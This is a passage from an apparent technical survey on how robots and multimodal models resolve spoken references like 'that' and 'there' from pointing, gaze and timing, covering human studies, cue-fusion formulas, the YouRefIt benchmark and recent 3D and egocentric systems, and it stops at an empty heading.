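Kranstedt, Lücking and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring and Reconstructing Pointing in Visual Contexts*, measured how pointing becomes less precise with distance. A seated speaker pointed at one of 32 toy aeroplane parts, arranged on a table in eight rows 20 cm apart, and another person tried to identify it. When speakers could only gesture, the other person made no mistakes in the nearest three rows, but made 4, 18, 42, 44 and 33 in the next five, out of at most 96 attempts per row. The mistakes began less than a metre from the speaker's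 end of the table.

The researchers also tracked the speakers' heads and index fingers. The rays landed in an almost circular scatter around each object in the nearest row and a long, blurred one in the farthest. Rays from the index finger and rays from the eye through the fingertip were about equally accurate, unlike in Bamani and colleagues' comparison. Speakers seem to have deliberately aimed beyond the objects in the farthest row, which may explain why that row had fewer mistakes than the two before it.

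When the participants could speak as well as point, they used more words for distant objects and almost all the mistakes disappeared. Kranstedt and colleagues conclude that pointing highlights an area but does not by itself pick out an object.

Lücking, Pfeiffer and Rieser (2015), in *Pointing and reference reconsidered*, use this to argue against a common theory in the philosophy of language, which holds that the accompanying gesture, and not the word's meaning, directly fixes what "this" refers to. They argue that gestures towards distant objects often fail to single one out, although listeners may still understand them. They propose that a listener starts with the region inside the cone and infers the referent by default, accepting the most likely candidate unless there is a reason not to. Poesio and Rieser, in *Anaphora and Direct Reference*, also argue that the referent is inferred in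 this way.

At close range the disagreement matters little in practice, because the cone often contains only one object. In the first three rows of the table, a robot could have relied on the gesture alone to identify the object. In the seventh row, where almost half the human guesses were wrong, it would have needed more information.

A robot can also give each object a probability that falls as its distance from the centre of the cone increases. *Context Aware Robot Navigation using Interactively Built Semantic Maps* (2017) uses measurements of earlier gestures for this. The system subtracts the average error from the angle between the ray and each object, which corrects a consistent tendency to point too high or too far to one side. It then compares what is left with the usual spread of errors. If the horizontal and vertical errors are independent, the distance score d is given by

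d² = (a/σₐ)² + (b/σ_b)²

where a and b are the corrected horizontal and vertical angles, and σₐ and σ_b are their usual spreads.

Suppose the horizontal spread is 5 degrees and two mugs are at the right height, one 5 degrees from the ray and the other 10 degrees. Their scores are 1 and 2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the gesture fits the first mug about 4.5 times as well as the second. This favours the first mug but does not rule out the second, and the robot can consider that when deciding whether to act. The result depends on measuring the spread under realistic conditions, because a cone based on one careful tester at a small table would be too narrow for a family in a kitchen.

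### Whether people can learn to point better

If pointers and onlookers use different lines, telling them so might help. Herbort and Kunde tested this in 2016 with pairs of people and a vertical scale of numbers 4 cm apart. They told one group of onlookers that most people put the finger between eye and target, and asked them to ignore the direction of the arm. This reduced the average error by about 25%.

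Some of these onlookers may not have followed the advice. When the researchers later asked how they had done the task, seven of the 12 mentioned the eye–finger line, and their average error was 11.6 cm. The others averaged 20.6 cm, about the same as people who had received no advice. Even the onlookers who used the eye–finger line placed the target too high, apparently because they found the outstretched arm hard to ignore.

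Instructions to the person pointing had mixed results. Closing the eyes after looking at the target, then pointing, cut the error by almost half, probably because pointers could no longer line up a fingertip with the target. Asking pointers to imagine holding a stick that reached the target made no significant difference. Resting the head on the shoulder, which brings the eye closer to the line of the arm, reduced the error at 2 m and 3 m. None of the instructions eliminated the error, which grew with distance in every condition.

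None of these methods would be comfortable in a kitchen. Changing the robot is more practical, since a programmer can make it use the eye–finger line every time and it has no lifelong habit of following the line of the arm. The speaker can help more by adding a few words or moving closer.

People already tend to move closer to what they point at. In Herbort and Krause's experiments (*Do pointers' choices of finger-referent distances reflect their representations of pointing accuracy?*), participants walked up to a map and pointed at one of several cities. They went closer to the map when the cities were closer together, as they would if they pictured a cone in front of the finger, but they went much closer than the cone required.

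## What gaze and timing add

When several objects lie inside a pointing cone, the speaker's gaze may show which one they mean. People usually look at a thing before they name it or reach for it, so a robot that knows where and when they looked has evidence beyond the pointing gesture. But people are always looking somewhere, even when it has nothing to do with the instruction.

### Measuring where someone is looking

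Eye-tracking glasses film the wearer's pupils and the scene in front of them, and software estimates where in that scene the wearer is looking. To turn this into a location in the room, the system must also know where the glasses are. For *A Multimodal Corpus for Mutual Gaze and Joint Attention*, Kontogiorgos, Avramova and colleagues put reflective markers on the glasses and 17 motion-capture cameras around the room. They recorded groups of three people planning the furniture of a virtual apartment on a large touchscreen.

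The glasses often gave no usable reading. The researchers discarded two of the 15 sessions because they could not calibrate the glasses, and another because of long gaps in the gaze data. On average, 40.8% of the gaze data was missing. Even with a good reading, the researchers could often identify only the area around an object, because several objects fell within the tracker's margin of error.

Head direction is easier to track than gaze and can substitute for it, since a camera or headset can follow it without seeing the pupils. In *Exploring Temporal Dependencies in Multimodal Referring Expressions with Mixed Reality*, Sibirtseva, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2019) calibrated a headset by having each participant look at 14 known points on a table. The estimated gaze position was then accurate to about 4.85 cm, which is enough to distinguish two mugs 20 cm apart but not two small blocks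 side by side.

Participants looked steadily at each point during this calibration, which probably made the method seem more accurate than it would be in conversation. Someone talking can glance from one mug to the next with their head still, and a head tracker would register no change. Stefanov, Salvi and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling of Human Visual Attention in Multiparty Open-World Dialogues*, estimated what people in a group were looking at. Their estimates were significantly worse when the person was speaking than when they were listening, and a robot taking instructions needs the estimate while the person is speaking.

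### Looking at one thing and meaning another

The apartment recordings contain 582 object references with usable gaze data. While referring to an object, speakers spent 47% of the time looking at the area around it and 32% looking at other objects. They spent the rest looking at the listeners or at nothing in particular. In 79 of the references, the speaker never looked at the object during the phrase.

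In an earlier study of pairs building furniture, Sibirtseva and colleagues found that participants often looked at each other more than at the object they were talking about, or spent longer looking at the next object while still describing the previous one. Someone who says "pass me that mug" may already be looking at the kettle, and a robot that chose whatever the speaker looked at longest would bring the kettle. This may help explain why gaze alone did so badly in the comparison of five rays.

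*The Reliability of Non-verbal Cues for Situated Reference Resolution and their Interplay* (Gross, Krenn and Scheutz, 2017) reused the 16 recordings of the tube task, which contain 207 references to objects, to measure how often each cue was right. Two annotators marked where each teacher looked and gestured, and they agreed closely on which object the teacher meant (Cohen's kappa of 0.918, where 1 is perfect agreement).

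| Cue | References where it was available | How often it indicated the right object |
|---|---|---|
| Words that fit only one object | 48 | 100% |
| Gesture | 37 | 76% |
| Gaze | 207 | 40% |

The gestures included holding an object up and hovering a hand over it, because the teachers often had no hand free to point. Some gestures misled because they lasted through several references, so the hand still indicated the first object when the teacher had moved on to the second. In others, the teacher gestured in different directions with each hand. The moving hand indicated the referent, while the still hand kept the learner's attention on something else.

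Gross and colleagues found no pattern that predicted when gaze would indicate the right object, and concluded that it was too unreliable for a robot to use in this kind of task. The object in a teacher's hand was a better cue. Of 55 phrases that fitted several objects, such as "the tube" when there were two, 28 referred to the object the teacher had picked up last and was still holding. This cue is less useful to a household robot, because someone asking it to fetch a mug usually isn't touching the mug.

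The 40% figure is also for gaze alone, and gaze may do better combined with words. *Chinese Whispers* (Kontogiorgos, Sibirtseva and Gustafson, 2020) describes 34 sessions in which one person told another how to assemble an IKEA stool from a table of similar-looking pieces. Both wore eye-tracking glasses and gloves with motion-capture markers. In a 2018 analysis of these recordings, the team trained a classifier to rank the pieces, using the instructor's words and the share of each phrase that people spent looking or pointing at each piece. The instructor's speech with head direction scored 88% and speech with gaze 85%, while single cues scored between 58% and 66%.

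*I see what you mean* (Ghaleb, Khaertdinov and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same analysis less favourably for gaze. It reports that pointing combined with speech reliably located objects, while gaze and head direction combined with speech gave only the general area. The two accounts may be compatible, because the percentages come from the average rank of the objects, and a classifier can do well on that measure while often ranking a wrong piece first and the right one second. The more cautious summary is safer to rely on for a robot that has to pick up one piece.

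### How far the eyes and hands run ahead of the words

Some of the ambiguity comes from checking gaze at the wrong moment. In *Where is "it"?* (Kaur, Tremaine and colleagues, 2003), people moved objects on a computer screen by looking and saying "Move it there". The fixation (a brief, steady look) that best identified the object came an average of 630 milliseconds before the person began to speak. Individual averages ranged from 150 to 1,200 milliseconds.

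A system that waited for the word "it" might find the person already looking at the destination. Choosing the fixation nearest the start of "Move" gave close to 95% accuracy. Timing differed widely between people but was fairly consistent for each person, so a robot could learn the timing of its regular users. However, everyone in this experiment gave the same three-word command, and ordinary requests vary more.

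In the apartment recordings, speakers looked at the object within the second before mentioning it in 450 of the 582 cases, turning to it 0.8 seconds ahead on average. The real lead was probably longer, because in 323 cases the speaker was already looking at the object when that one-second window began, and the analysis could not count any earlier looking.

Gestures can come before or after the related words. Ghaleb and colleagues allowed for a gap of a few hundred milliseconds by matching each gesture with two seconds of speech. They studied gestures that depict an object's shape, but anyone building a system that matches pointing to words must also choose how much speech to consider for each gesture.

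Sibirtseva and colleagues tested whether a model of these gaps helps to find the right object. Thirty people wearing the headset each asked for 20 Lego blocks, one at a time, from a table with several blocks of the same colour and shape. A hidden researcher played the part of the robot. For each look, the model used the gap

ΔT = T(word) − T(look)

and it treated pointing gestures in the same way. If a person's head settles on a block at 0.6 seconds and they say "this" at 0.8 seconds, ΔT is 0.2 seconds. From the recordings, the model learned which gaps were typical when people looked or pointed at the block they wanted. Three patterns were common: a look at the block as the request began, a look and a pointing gesture around a word such as "this", and a look around a descriptive word such as "blue".

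Without timing, the system's first guess was right in 56% of requests, and it took an average of 25 seconds to reach a decision. With timing, accuracy rose to 68% and the average time fell to 15 seconds. Adjusting the model to each person's own timing raised accuracy to 77% and cut the average time to 13 seconds, which is still slow for a request for a Lego block.

### Matching two gestures to "that" and "there"

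"Put that there" takes about a second to say, so a two-second window around either gesture can contain both "that" and "there". The robot then needs a rule for matching each word to a gesture.

Suppose someone points at a mug at 0.2 seconds, says "that" at 0.3 and "there" at 0.6, and settles their finger on the shelf at 1.2. A rule that matches each word to the nearest gesture in time would match both words to the mug, since "there" is also closer in time to the first gesture than to the second. The robot would then pick up the mug and put it back in the same place instead of on the shelf.

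Pairing gestures with words in order solves this case, but it fails if the robot misses the quick gesture at the mug. The robot then pairs "that" with the shelf and has no gesture left for "there". If the robot detects both gestures but swaps them, it may move something from the shelf to where the mug stands. This would be a wrong-target action even if both pointing rays were perfectly accurate.

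The verb can help a robot notice a missed gesture. "Put" requires an object and a place, so a robot that has found only one gesture for "put that there" has reason to suspect that it missed one. The verb can also help show what "here" refers to. In recordings by Gross and colleagues, "here" in "you have to take this tube here" refers to the tube, but in "you have to insert this tube here" it refers to the place where the tube goes.

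Pauses help too. If there was no pause between a phrase such as "this tube" and "here", both probably referred to the same thing, while a pause suggested a second object or a place. A speech recogniser that outputs only text loses this evidence, so a robot should also keep the time of each word.

### Gaze2Act: selecting an object by looking at it

A designer can avoid much of the timing problem by asking the user to look deliberately. In *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the operator of a humanoid robot wears Meta's Aria glasses, looks at an object and says a keyword. The system uses the gaze point at that moment and ignores later looks until the next keyword. This is close to Bolt's voice button, except that the user points with the eyes instead of the wrist.

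The glasses and the robot see the scene from different positions, so the system has to find the same object in both images. First, a segmentation model outlines the object at the gaze point in the egocentric view. It then outlines every candidate in the robot's view. A vision model describes each outlined region as a list of numbers, f, and the system chooses the candidate k with the highest value of

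cos(f_operator, f_k)

This value is higher the more alike the two regions look to the vision model.

The system indicates the chosen object to the VLA in two ways. It draws a coloured outline around the object in the robot's camera image, as a visual prompt, and adds a bright patch if the operator is selecting a part, such as a hammer's handle. It also encodes the object's position and appearance and feeds them directly into the part of the VLA that generates movements. The spoken instruction can then be as general as "hand over the outlined object".

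Zuo and colleagues compared this gaze-guided system with three that relied on language. One was the same VLA, GR00T N1.5, without gaze. The others, RoboGround and ControlVLA, used a description to find the object and then marked its region for the VLA. They rebuilt both on GR00T, trained all four systems on the same demonstrations and gave the language systems the most specific descriptions they could, such as "the red patterned cup with white lid". Each system attempted each of 15 tasks 50 times.

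| System | Reached for the intended object | Completed object tasks | Completed tasks involving a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T alone | 33.6% | 24.2% | 21.2% |
| RoboGround | 60.6% | 44.6% | 29.6% |
| ControlVLA | 68.0% | 46.4% | 31.6% |
| Gaze2Act | 93.0% | 89.0% | 72.4% |

The advantage of gaze varied a lot between objects. With bread of the kinds used in training, Gaze2Act reached for the right piece in 98% of attempts, compared with 40% for the best language system. With familiar cups, RoboGround did slightly better than Gaze2Act, at 96% compared with 92%. A good description can evidently be enough when the object is easy to describe and detect.

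Both routes into the VLA contributed. In a separate test of putting a chosen piece of bread into a chosen bowl, the robot succeeded in 17 of 60 attempts with neither route, 34 with the visual prompt alone, 40 with the direct input alone and 55 with both. For grasping a chosen part of a hammer, the visual prompt helped more than the direct input, with counts of 15, 28, 19 and 39 in the same order.

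These results do not show how well the system would interpret ordinary glances, because the operator chose when to look and confirmed the choice with a keyword. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that real gaze can drift or be exploratory. The objects were also similar but not identical, with croissants beside cream buns or a dark red fruit beside a light red one. Because the system matches objects by appearance, it has little basis for telling two identical mugs apart, even if the operator looks straight at one of them.

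In the hardest test, the operator changed the target while the robot was moving towards a cup, by looking at another cup and repeating the keyword without changing the instruction. The system had to find the new cup from a different viewpoint, among similar cups, and redirect the robot's movement. Gaze2Act succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, ControlVLA in five and RoboGround in four. An operator who notices the robot reaching for the wrong cup therefore cannot rely on looking at the right one to correct it, and would be safer stopping the robot first.

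## How words, gesture and scene are combined into one choice

Words and gestures often leave several candidates open, so a robot needs a way to weigh them together. The usual method scores each candidate on how well it fits the words and how well it fits the gesture, then multiplies the two scores:

posterior ∝ fit to the words × fit to the gesture

The *posterior* is the probability of each candidate given all the cues. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The robot divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to one.

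Suppose someone says "that mug" and points towards three mugs. Mug A is close to the speaker, so the word "that" gives it a weight of only 0.2, while B and C get 0.4 each. The mugs lie 15, 2 and 6 degrees off the pointing ray. If the angular error follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a spread of 5 degrees, the fit to the gesture of a mug at angle θ is

exp(−θ² / (2 × 5²))

| Mug | Fit to the words | Angle from the ray | Fit to the gesture | Product | Posterior |
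|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 15° | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| B | 0.4 | 2° | 0.923 | 0.369 | 65% |
| C | 0.4 | 6° | 0.487 | 0.195 | 34% |

The gesture almost eliminates A but leaves real doubt about whether the speaker means B or C. A robot that picked up B would be wrong about one time in three, and whether it should ask first depends on how serious a mistake would be.

One descriptive word can outweigh the gesture. If the speaker says "that blue mug" and the robot's camera gives C a weight of 0.9 for being blue and the other two 0.05 each, C's posterior probability rises to about 90%, even though B is closer to the pointing ray.

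### When the product is misleading

Multiplying the scores is correct only if the cues are independent once the referent is fixed. For example, if the speaker means mug B, an error in the gesture must not make an error in the words, or in another reading of the gesture, more likely.

Video can easily break this assumption. If the robot treats ten frames of the same motionless arm as ten separate gestures, it multiplies in the gesture score ten times, and B's posterior rises from 65% to 99.8%. The extra frames add almost no information, because whatever made the ray inaccurate in the first frame also affects the other nine.

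Speakers also adjust one cue to suit the other. Kranstedt and colleagues' participants, for example, used more words for distant objects. Someone who says only "that" may therefore believe the gesture is clear enough, and a simple product of the cues leaves out this small piece of evidence.

Failing to detect a candidate causes worse errors. If the speaker means C but the kettle hides it from the camera, B's posterior rises to 99.4%, which means only that B fits better than A.

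### Updating the choice while the person speaks

*Interpreting Multimodal Referring Expressions in Real Time* (Whitney, Eldon and colleagues, 2016) describes an early system that repeated this calculation 14 times a second. It used a *Bayes filter*, a method for updating probabilities as new evidence arrives. Each update began by moving the probabilities slightly towards equality, in case the person had switched to another object. Without new evidence, an object at 100% would fall to about 90% in a second. The filter then multiplied each object's probability by how well the object fit any new word and the direction of each forearm.

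The researchers gave the pointing error a spread of one radian, or about 57 degrees, so that a swinging arm would not determine which object was chosen. The wide spread also limits the damage from counting a steady gesture many times. The filter ignored any arm that pointed far away from every known object. This helps when someone is only scratching their nose, but it also discards the evidence when someone points at an object the robot has failed to detect.

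Thirteen people tested the system by standing in front of a table and asking for one of four objects placed about 30 cm apart. By the end of a trial, the filter's top choice was right 91% of the time with both cues, 80% with gesture alone and 46% with speech alone. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Many people said something like "hand me that", which did not help the speech model identify the object. For one participant who mixed the cues more evenly, the filter was right 46% of the time with gesture alone, 42% with speech alone and 86% with both.

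In a further 40 trials, a robot handed over an object as soon as the estimated probability that it was the requested one passed 70%. The robot gave the right object after one request in 26 trials, gave the right object after further requests in six, and gave the wrong object in eight. These errors are not surprising, because a 70% threshold would allow up to 30% of handovers to be wrong even if the probabilities were accurate.

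Whitney and colleagues traced the wrong handovers mainly to the body tracker, which placed the person's skeleton slightly too high, so the calculated ray passed closer to the object behind the intended one. This kind of error persists from frame to frame, so more frames would probably have led the filter to assign the wrong object a higher probability.

The scene and the task can add a third factor, which is how likely each object was before the person spoke or pointed:

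posterior ∝ prior probability × fit to the words × fit to the gesture

For a simulated kitchen with 70 ingredients, Whitney and colleagues estimated this prior from 42,212 recipes. People typed 1,640 requests, and the researchers simulated gestures that narrowed the choice to a small group of ingredients. With a gesture towards a group of three and no words, knowing the previous ingredient raised accuracy from 23% to 43%. When there was also an ambiguous request, it raised accuracy only from 74% to 78%, and with a clear request, from 95% to 96%. A prior is most useful when the other evidence is weak, but a wrong prior can also do the most harm then.

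The word score can be wrong when a request mentions a landmark. Someone typed "get me the soy sauce it is next to the garlic", and the system, which scored each word separately, counted "garlic" as evidence that the person wanted garlic. A prior based on how often recipes use each ingredient also favoured garlic. The system switched to soy sauce when it took into account that the previous ingredient was coconut milk, but it still had not interpreted "next to".

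### YouRefIt and how it is scored

Most recent systems replace these hand-made scores with a neural network that learns from examples how to combine the cues. The standard set of examples is *YouRefIt*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021). They asked people online to film themselves at home or at work, pointing at objects and naming them for an imagined person at the camera. After each reference, the person tapped the object so the annotators knew which one was meant. The collection has 4,195 references to 395 kinds of object in 432 indoor scenes, and the average phrase is fewer than four words long.

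In the main test, a system gets one photograph and the written phrase, and must draw a box around the referent. The score depends on how well this box matches the annotators' box:

IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area the boxes cover

A prediction passes if its intersection over union (IoU) exceeds a threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If a system finds the right mug but draws the box a quarter of its width too far to one side, the IoU is 0.6, which passes the first two thresholds but not the third. A box around a separate mug beside it scores 0.

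The 0.25 threshold therefore comes closest to measuring whether the system chose the right object. When Chen and colleagues gave 1,000 of the photographs to human annotators, the annotators passed 94.2% of the time at 0.25 but only 53.3% at 0.75, because their boxes were not exact enough rather than because they misunderstood the pointing.

### Systems that followed YouRefIt

The first model from Chen and colleagues combined the photograph and the phrase with two maps, one of the person's pose and one of the regions likely to contain the object, given the gesture. It scored 54.7% at the 0.25 threshold. Later systems improved on it mainly by using the pointing line more explicitly.

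Eyiokur and colleagues' paper on CAPE describes the 2023 Touch-Line Transformer, which learns to predict both the referent's box and the line from the speaker's eye to the fingertip. During training, the model is penalized if the object it chooses lies in a different direction from the one the line indicates. At the 0.25 threshold, it scored 71.1%, compared with 69.5% for a version that used the elbow-to-wrist line.

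CAPE uses two models, one for the head line and one for the wrist line. Each model receives its line as an input, drawn as a bright band across a dark image, and proposes boxes. CLIP, a separate model that measures how well an image matches a text, helps to choose between the boxes. The two models scored 72.9% and 69.6% on their own and 75.0% together.

In a simpler version of the model, feeding both lines into a single network scored 70.2%, compared with 71.9% for the head line alone, probably because the network could not determine which line was more reliable when they disagreed. Using CLIP for the final choice may not help if two identical mugs lie near the two lines, because both match the phrase "that mug" about equally well.

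CAPE also sometimes chose the wrong object along the pointing line because it had no depth information. To address this, *A Multimodal Depth-Aware Method for Embodied Reference Understanding* (Eyiokur, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) trains one model with estimated depth and another with 20 reworded versions of each phrase. If the two models' top boxes nearly coincide, the system accepts the box from the model trained on reworded phrases. Otherwise, it selects the box closest to the pointing line from the two top boxes and any high-confidence second choices.

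Combining the two models raised the score to 78.7%, compared with 70.8% for the depth model alone and 73.2% for the other. A single model trained with both additions reached only 66.1%, so extra evidence does not necessarily improve the score.

*Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding* (2026) reports the best result so far. Li, Zhong and colleagues trained a small multimodal language model to work through a series of internal steps before answering. They trained the first step on the position and direction of the finger, and the next four on what the target looks like. On YouRefIt, the model scored 85.0% at the 0.25 threshold with this training and 76.6% without it.

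| System | IoU above 0.25 | IoU above 0.5 | IoU above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouRefIt model (2021) | 54.7% | 40.5% | 14.0% |
| Touch-Line Transformer (2023) | 71.1% | 63.5% | 39.0% |
| AD-DINO (2024) | 76.3% | 72.4% | 55.4% |
| CAPE (2025) | 75.0% | 65.4% | 35.7% |
| Depth-aware method (2025) | 78.7% | 67.6% | 38.1% |
| Spatial Latent Reasoning (2026) | 85.0% | 77.6% | 54.1% |
| Human annotators | 94.2% | 85.8% | 53.3% |

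Li and colleagues, who compiled most of these scores, warn that the papers used different measures and test procedures, so differences of a point or two mean little. Machines have caught up with people only in drawing tight boxes, as the last column shows. At the 0.25 threshold, the newest system still fails on 15% of the photographs, compared with about 6% for people.

The results for Grounding DINO, a general object detector that works from a text description, are another reason for caution about the 0.75 threshold. It has no special method for interpreting pointing and scored only 57.9% at the 0.25 threshold, but it scored 42.3% at 0.75, ahead of the Touch-Line Transformer, CAPE and the depth-aware method. A designer who compared only the scores at 0.75 might choose the system that more often finds the wrong object.

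At the 0.25 threshold, the depth-aware method found 88.4% of large objects but only 65.7% of small ones, which filled less than 0.48% of the photograph. In a full-HD image, 0.48% is a square of about 100 by 100 pixels, roughly the size a mug might appear from across a kitchen.

Scores also fall when the dataset changes. Eyiokur and colleagues tested the depth-aware method on pointing images that were not in its training data, and its score at the 0.25 threshold fell from 78.7% to 62.7%. The Touch-Line Transformer's score fell from 71.1% to 47.7%. The lower figures are probably a better guide to how such a system would perform in a new home.

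The main YouRefIt test also skips several steps a robot would have to perform. The people who made the videos had instructions to avoid ambiguity and keep the object in view. Annotators then picked frames in which the person was holding a clear pointing pose. When Chen and colleagues had models find such frames in the videos, the best model found only 38% of them, and 57% of the frames it selected were correct. A robot that starts from the wrong frame may fail even if it could have interpreted the correct one.

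### Scenes in three dimensions

Some systems draw a box around the referent in a *point cloud*, a set of coloured points with positions in three dimensions, because a box in a photograph does not show how far a robot must drive or reach.

Few recordings exist of people pointing in such scenes, so *Ges3ViG* (Mane, Sen and colleagues, 2025) added virtual people. Its software looked for empty floor space with a clear view of an object, placed a person there and pointed the person's arm at the object, with a random error of up to 9 degrees. A language model then wrote a phrase that someone pointing at the object might use. The resulting dataset has about 35,000 references.

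The Ges3ViG model detects the objects and the person, estimates the positions of the person's joints, and combines the gesture with the phrase at two stages. At an IoU threshold of 0.25, measured by volume, it found 84.6% of objects that were the only one of their kind in the scene, 67.6% of objects that had others of the same kind around them, and 70.9% overall.

The software rotates each virtual person's arm around the shoulder until it points at the object, with some random error. Real people usually aim from the eye, so a model could do well on this dataset by following the line from the shoulder along the arm, but that method would mislead it in a real room.

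*GVT3D* (Shah, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed shoulder line with a direction that the model learns from the shoulder, elbow, wrist and fingertip of each arm. It also lets the words, the gesture and the objects influence one another's representations before it scores any candidate. The model scored 79.2% overall, and 63.2% without this early combination.

At the end, GVT3D adds two scores instead of multiplying them:

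final score = w₀ × content score + w₁ × pointing score

The content score already combines the words, gesture and objects, while the pointing score measures only how close an object lies to the estimated direction. For each scene, the model sets the weights of the two scores, which add up to one. Multiplying scores almost rules out a candidate that fits one cue very poorly, whereas adding them lets a good fit to the other cue make up for it. How the scores were combined mattered little here, because the content score alone did nearly as well as the full model.

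A learned combination can adjust to poor data. When the researchers added noise to the points around the person, the gesture's share of the decision fell by more than half, and the words' share rose from about 31% to 44%. A fixed formula would keep giving the gesture the same share unless someone had programmed it to detect the noise.

To save time, GVT3D can restrict its slowest image processing to the objects closest to the pointing direction. Keeping ten objects made it almost three times as fast as Ges3ViG and slightly more accurate. The fewer it kept below ten, the more often it missed the referent in crowded scenes, because the object closest to the pointing direction was often not the one the speaker described. As with the hidden mug, the model could not select an object that was missing from its candidates, although here the camera had seen it.

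Shah and colleagues also tried both models in 30 real scenes, after training GVT3D further on 80 examples of real people pointing. Six people judged GVT3D's choice correct in 70% of cases and Ges3ViG's in 56%. With only 30 scenes, the size of the gap is uncertain, but both figures suggest that a mobile robot would often head towards the wrong object.

### What each cue contributes

Researchers can estimate how much a cue contributes by removing it and measuring how far accuracy falls. The table shows the results of several such tests, and all but the first use the 0.25 threshold. A dash means the researchers did not run that comparison with the same model.

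| Test | Words and gesture | Gesture without informative words | Words without gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four objects on a table, Whitney and colleagues | 91% | 80% | 46% |
| YouRefIt, main model, Chen and colleagues | 54.7% | 41.4% | – |
| YouRefIt, ReSC model, Chen and colleagues | 49.2% | – | 34.3% |
| YouRefIt with indirect requests, Guo and colleagues | 53.2% | 35.4% | 48.5% |
| 3D scenes, GVT3D, Shah and colleagues | 79.2% | 69.3% | 34.8% |

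Chen and colleagues removed the gesture by painting the person out of the photographs before training ReSC, a model designed to find objects from descriptions. Shah and colleagues removed the virtual person from the scene. They replaced every phrase with "this one" to remove the information in the words.

*Beyond Object Categories* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired the YouRefIt photographs with requests that never name the object, such as wanting to dry oneself when the referent is a towel. The multimodal language model tested was helped more by the purpose of the request than by an instruction to look where the person was pointing. In the table and 3D tests, however, the gesture contributed more than the words.

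Removing either cue lowered accuracy in every test, but the size of the loss depends on the test's design. For example, four objects 30 cm apart are easy to distinguish by pointing. The phrases in the 3D dataset are short because a language model wrote them to accompany pointing. M3DRef-CLIP, a 3D system that uses only language, scored 65.5% on the original scenes, whose descriptions are about twice as long. GVT3D's 34.8% without gestures therefore shows how poorly short phrases work without the gestures they were written for, not how well a robot could do with a full description.

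The "this one" result is the most relevant to deictic expressions. When the only words given were "this one", GVT3D lost 10 percentage points, while Ges3ViG lost about 25 and fell to 46.1%. GVT3D's 69.3% is encouraging, but it comes from tests with virtual people whose pointing errors never exceed 9 degrees.

Learning the pointing direction can make a model less accurate if it does not also learn what the target looks like. On a set of first-person photographs with several similar objects, Li and colleagues found that training on the finger's direction alone lowered the average IoU from 0.361 to 0.286. Training on both the direction and the target's appearance raised it to 0.421.

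### Take That for Me: when the speaker is out of view

All the systems described so far need to see the person. At home, someone may say "take that for me" from behind the robot, so that it hears the words but misses the gesture. *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) presents MIEL, a system for this situation, and tests it in a room furnished like a home.

The robot first explores the room and makes a map of the objects in it. In the experiment, the map contained 114 objects of 39 kinds. When someone speaks, an array of microphones estimates the direction of the voice, and the robot turns that way if it cannot already see the person. Its camera then locates the person's eyes and wrists. MIEL calculates three probabilities for every object on the map:

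- how well the object's label and picture match the request
- how well its position matches the Japanese demonstrative
- how close it lies to the line from the person's eye through the wrist.

For the second probability, MIEL draws a fuzzy region in the room. It centres the region on the speaker's wrist for a *kono*-type word ("this"), on the robot for a *sono*-type word, and on the place where the speaker is pointing for an *ano*-type word.

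MIEL multiplies the three probabilities and sends the top five objects, with their pictures, to the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o either picks one or asks the person a question. If the answer does not identify the object, MIEL adds the answer to the request, repeats the calculation and chooses the most probable object without asking a second question.

The researchers tried 30 requests in three versions, each less informative than the last. The table shows how often the first choice was correct. ECRAP is an earlier system from the same group that uses demonstratives and pointing but cannot locate a voice or ask questions.

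| Method | "Bring me that stuffed pig" | "Bring me that doll" | "Bring me that" | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECRAP, speaker in view | 57% | 53% | 17% | 42% |
| ECRAP, speaker out of view | 27% | 27% | not possible | 27% |
| MIEL, in or out of view | 63% | 60% | 37% | 53% |
| MIEL without the question | 53% | 40% | 13% | 36% |
| MIEL without sound direction, speaker out of view | 40% | 37% | 20% | 32% |
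| Person, no question allowed | 97% | 93% | 67% | 86% |
| Person, question allowed | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

MIEL did equally well whether or not the speaker started in view because it located the voice to within 29 degrees in every trial, which is close enough to bring the speaker into the camera's view. The researchers recorded the voice directions and body positions in advance, and they assumed the robot would see the speaker once it had turned. A noisy kitchen or a badly lit room could bring the result closer to the 32% that MIEL achieved without sound direction.

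The question helped most when the request contained only "that", raising the success rate from 13% to 37%. Even so, MIEL chose the wrong object in 42 of the 90 requests. The experiment ended once MIEL had chosen, but a robot that then acted on these 42 choices would have fetched the wrong object each time.

MIEL ranked the referent among its top five candidates in 79% of requests, but in about a quarter of all requests it ranked the referent second to fifth. Oyama and colleagues partly blame the questions. GPT-4o repeatedly asked what the object was for, which does little to distinguish two cups. They also suggest that the human participants may have used the speaker's gaze, which MIEL did not use. But people also found bare "that" hard, choosing the wrong object in a third of those requests when they could not ask questions.

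MIEL multiplies its probabilities, which may add to the errors. Wrist position affects both the pointing score and the region for "this", so one tracking mistake can lower the right object's score twice. The region for *sono* is based on the meaning "near the listener", but Gudde and colleagues found that Japanese speakers often don't use the word that way. If someone says *sono* about a cup halfway across the room, MIEL will favour objects beside the robot.

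MIEL also cannot choose anything missing from its map, and it does not handle objects that have moved since the robot explored the room. This could be a frequent problem in a home, because people often ask for things they have just used and put down somewhere else.

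## How multimodal language models misread a pointing hand

Someone wearing smart glasses can point at a jar and ask "what's this?" The camera's *egocentric view* shows the hand and the jar but not the speaker's face, so the model cannot draw a line from eye to fingertip. The survey *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) treats resolving such references as a core problem for these devices because spoken commands to them are often short and rely on words like "this" and "there".

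Three benchmarks with similar names came out in March and April 2026. EgoPoint-Bench tests a multimodal language model with questions about single images, EgoPointVQA uses questions about short videos, and EgoPoint-Ground requires the model to draw a box around the referent.

### EgoPoint-Bench

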